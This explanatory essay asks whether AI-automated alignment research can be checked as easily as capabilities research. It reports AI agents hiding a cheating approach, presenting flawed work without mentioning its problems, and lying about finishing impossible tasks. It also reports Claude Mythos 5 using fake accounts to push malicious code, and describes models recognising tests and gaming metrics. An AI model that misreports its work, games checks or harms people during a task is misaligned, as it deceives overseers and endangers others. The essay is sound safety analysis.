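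Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite almost three years of progress between them. GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same loss gained capability over time about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. Developers can measure much of this progress with benchmarks that, like loss, are scored by a computer.

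Pachocki wants AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. A limit could be a single number, such as 0.7, but the milestone is much harder to define. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a similar comparison in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

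A company could still game the limit. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite and the model looks incapable. Auditors would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Companies would have a reason to try such tricks only if loss restricted what they could build, whereas a researcher who uses loss to improve a model wants an accurate reading. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

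### Tests that a model can recognise

Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would behave well where failure would be catastrophic, for example if it had a chance to take control of the computers it runs on. They can't test this in the real situation, so they have to build a harmless imitation, and the model may recognise that it isn't real.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have believed this, and the figure doesn't show that it would have behaved worse otherwise. But a good result could mean either that the model is aligned or that it behaved well because it suspected a test, and repeating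 the same test won't show which. Pretraining loss has no equivalent problem, because recognising the test doesn't help a model predict the next word.

A security incident in July 2026 shows how hard alignment results can be to interpret. During an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could be due to better training or to greater awareness of being tested.

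Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous, because the model may believe that the people it harms are simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but its justifications for this were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice is sensible, but it is a judgment about what a test result means, and researchers don't need to make such a judgment to read a loss curve.

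### How sincere research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that these difficulties could seriously mislead a developer even if no AI attempts sabotage. They imagine AI agents doing more and more of the alignment research on their own successors. Each generation helps people produce an *overall safety assessment* of the next, which is an estimate of the probability that it is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new generation, which then helps to assess the one after it. The paper is about alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong, which is more dangerous than failing to align a model and knowing it.

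Alignment researchers can't observe the behaviour they care about, so they study proxies such as honesty tests, small models trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. They then have to decide what each result implies for the real system. Capabilities researchers use proxies too, but theirs are usually close to what they want, so they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. In alignment research, even a task that seems well defined can require many judgment calls. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them and interpret what the model did.

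A safety assessment also has to combine many results that may share the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If the assumption is true, a scheming model produces a reassuring result 30% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that isn't scheming. If the assumption is false, the study is uninformative because both kinds of model produce a reassuring result 90% of the time.

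If the ten assumptions are unrelated, a scheming model passes each study with a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Each reassuring result therefore divides the odds of scheming by 0.9 / 0.36 = 2.5. The odds start at 1 to 9, and ten results reduce them to about 1 to 86,000.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model does as well as an honest one on every study. The ten results together can then divide the odds of scheming by only about 10, leaving them at about 1 to 90. An assessor who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk nearly a thousandfold, even though all ten studies reported their results correctly. A hundred more such studies would barely change the odds, but a single study that relied on a different assumption would reduce them to about 1 to 225.

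Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the "persona selection model", a theory that an AI assistant's behaviour comes from a character that training selects. Researchers could list that assumption and look for studies that don't need it. But they may not know about other shared assumptions, some of which could suddenly stop being true. For instance, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this couldn't happen would fail at once.

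Another part of the argument is that errors in AI research will be unusually hard for reviewers to find. People reject the mistakes they notice, so training on their approval leaves the ones they miss. The experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that this can happen on a small scale, since people accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained with human-like feedback. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model being tested could read the name, and a reviewer might never think to check for this. Reviewers would also have more papers to read, and some arguments might use concepts that no human understands.

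Researchers in other sciences also make errors like these, but later experiments expose them and the field recovers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

This last step is strong for the decision to deploy a model that could do irreversible harm, but weaker for the research leading up to it. Researchers could study the July incident, a real-world failure, after it happened, and lesser failures will probably keep providing some feedback. The claim about AI errors also needs more evidence. The paper cites a test in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but people can catch that kind of mistake fairly easily. The problem of shared assumptions follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on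 such evidence, and it applies to human research as well.

According to the paper, both of the main remedies have gaps. Developers could train agents on a related task that is easier to check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the agents become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agents will learn the wrong thing. Scalable oversight could break an assessment into smaller questions, but some of them would still be hard to judge. Debate and similar methods also have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another. One untested proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to track.

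### One user's experience

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks AI is already less useful for safety research than it appears. In April 2026, he described months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. His impression was that models were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work was hard to check.

On one project, Greenblatt had several AI agents work separately on a task with a numerical score, then had another agent merge their approaches. One approach cheated blatantly, which made its results look much better. The merging agent didn't clearly report this, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combination. When he asked about cheating, the agent confirmed it immediately. Another time, he asked an agent for a set of questions that take several steps to answer, but in the first version, the question gave away the answer to one of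 the steps. The agent showed him a neat sample without mentioning the problem, but identified it as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

Greenblatt thinks such behaviour slows safety research more than capabilities research, because more of safety research is hard to check. He describes the slowdown in safety research as only "modestly larger" at present, but expects the difference to grow as companies fix the parts of the problem that matter most to their customers. He is more worried about purely conceptual work, on which he says models barely seem to try. Unreliability also means that people need a more capable, and so more dangerous, model to get the same amount of useful safety work done.

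Separate AI reviewers helped him, but only partly. Where the problems were worst, his tailored prompts and reviewers together resolved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. Some write-ups misled the reviewers, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers also seemed somewhat worse at judging a project when its agents had used regular reviews to decide what to work on, as one would expect if the agents were learning to satisfy reviewers.

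Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, within a year. He gave a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts cover work about as hard to check as his own and about as close to the limits of the models' abilities. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can help with checking.

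This is one person's account, and he points out that his use of the models was unusual. He gave them very large or difficult tasks and often left them unsupervised for long periods, which probably made the problems more common. He also found it hard to tell whether a model was misleading him or had made a mistake. Other people had told him that OpenAI's Codex oversold its work less but was less competent at loosely specified tasks.

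Greenblatt's forecasts run until April 2027, so nobody can score them yet. The later evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview cheated less often than Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks, but when Epoch tested much newer models in November, they still preferred their own output to better human work. Neither test compared safety research with capabilities research, so the claim that safety research suffers modestly more still depends on Greenblatt's judgment.

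### Whether companies will fix the problem anyway

An agent that hides a failed experiment wastes a capabilities researcher's time as well, so AI companies have good reason to make their models more reliable. Greenblatt expects them to fix the problems that are easy to notice fairly quickly. Whether safety research benefits depends on how they do it, and he describes four possible routes:

| How companies make AI research reliable | Likely effect on safety research, according to Greenblatt |
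|---|---|
| Collect good training data and grades for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to check | Little improvement, except on work that resembles capabilities research |
| Focus on metrics that are easy to check and train AI to be extremely good at raising them | No help with work that is harder to check |
| Develop methods like scalable oversight for tasks on which people mostly agree | Helps some safety research, but falls far short of making it safe to leave to AI |
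| Rely on general methods that make good behaviour carry over to new tasks | Solves most or all of the problem if models aren't scheming, but does little about scheming |

Relying on easy metrics looks practical, since TasteVal found that one model used its experiments more efficiently than experts when it could see a score. A company that wanted only faster capabilities research might not look for other methods. More general methods would help safety much more, but the evidence is mixed on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

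Carlsmith gives a reason to expect companies to go beyond automatic scores. They also want to sell AI that can design products, plan business strategies and look for cancer treatments, and those scores won't be enough for such jobs. If alignment research is about as hard to evaluate as biology, the methods that make AI reliable in biology should help with alignment too. He recognises that this help could come too late if a company automates capabilities research first.

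Commercial pressure could also make the problem worse. Companies may train models on customers' real work, partly to stop the models from cutting corners. Greenblatt worries that this would reward a model whenever a mistake went unnoticed, which could teach it to hide mistakes for longer. He suggests that safety researchers concentrate on the tasks that are hardest to check, because companies will probably work on the rest anyway.

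### Alignment research with a score

Some alignment research already has a metric of its own. In *weak-to-strong* experiments, a weaker model labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

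performance gap recovered = (A − W) / (S − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers, and A is its accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If W is 60%, S is 80% and A is 75%, the strong model has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 would mean that it did no better than its teacher.

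Some alignment research aims to improve a score that a computer can calculate without a human judge. AI agents can try different training methods to raise the score, as they would with a capability benchmark. Anthropic researchers set agents to work on a problem of this kind in 2026, and Bowkis and colleagues cite the project as an example of alignment research that AI can do at an early stage of automation. The project is a counterexample to the claim that alignment research is always harder to check than capabilities research.

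Like other proxy rewards, the metric can be gamed. An agent could get correct answers from somewhere other than the weak model, for example by running the programs that the strong model is supposed to judge by reading them. This would raise the score without showing that weak supervision works. One commenter on Greenblatt's post expected that anyone looking closely at such a project would find a lot of reward hacking as well as real progress, and said that telling the two apart is the whole difficulty of the field.

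The researchers can calculate S only because they have the correct answers, which nobody will have when people supervise a model on problems beyond them. Even after a high score achieved without cheating, they still have to judge whether a method that corrects a small model's mistakes would also correct human ones. People currently choose the metrics and make these judgments. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to propose their own metrics later, and a flaw in one of those would carry over into all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

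### Normal science and conceptual research

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric such as pretraining loss improves. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, argue about what the results mean, and test their interpretations with further experiments. They can evaluate conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and some political debate, only by thinking and arguing about it. People have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research.

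Some alignment research involves things researchers can count, such as how often a model cheats or flatters its users, and much of the rest is normal science. The conceptual part includes identifying new dangers, planning an overall strategy and making a safety case. Capabilities research also involves more than improving a metric, since researchers need good judgment to choose experiments and interpret data.

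Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The disagreements over OpenAI's loss curve show that even a simple number can be hard to explain. But capabilities researchers can often make progress without settling such disagreements. If a new training method lowers the loss and improves the model's work, they can keep it even if they are wrong about why it worked. An alignment researcher who is wrong about why a model passed a test may also be wrong about how it will behave after release.

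Carlsmith is still hopeful, partly because his goal is more modest than aligning a superintelligence. He wants AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and work at that level should be easier for people to evaluate than work far beyond human ability. People can also evaluate the process that produced the work. For example, a reader who can't check the physics in a string theory textbook might trust it because of what is known about its authors. Similarly, researchers could study how a model behaves on tasks they can check and examine its internal workings, then use what they learn to decide how far to trust it on other tasks. Judging a model this way is harder than judging a human colleague, who usually gives good evidence of trying to do honest research.

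His plan is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first. Huge numbers of AI researchers could then run experiments on debate, interpretability and the detection of scheming, and people could use the results to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that this first stage won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. A safety case for these AI researchers would still be partly conceptual, but he thinks people might be able to do most of the conceptual work.

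Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the same step, because people would have to combine many related experimental results into a single judgment. The disagreement is partly about how many results there would be. Carlsmith's plan would look sound if a few decisive experiments could establish that a model was safe, because people could examine each one carefully. But if the case for safety depended on thousands of results with overlapping assumptions, people would have to rely on AI to tell them which ones mattered.

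The premise that oversight work is no harder to check than capabilities work therefore holds reasonably well for experiments, but not for the overall judgment that a powerful model is safe. Capabilities research has no close equivalent of that judgment, because a company can usually find out whether a model is more capable by using it. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of judging safety slows alignment research. Researchers could start by comparing how often experts agree about each kind of work. Baig and colleagues estimated this agreement for safety proposals, but they didn't test capabilities proposals.
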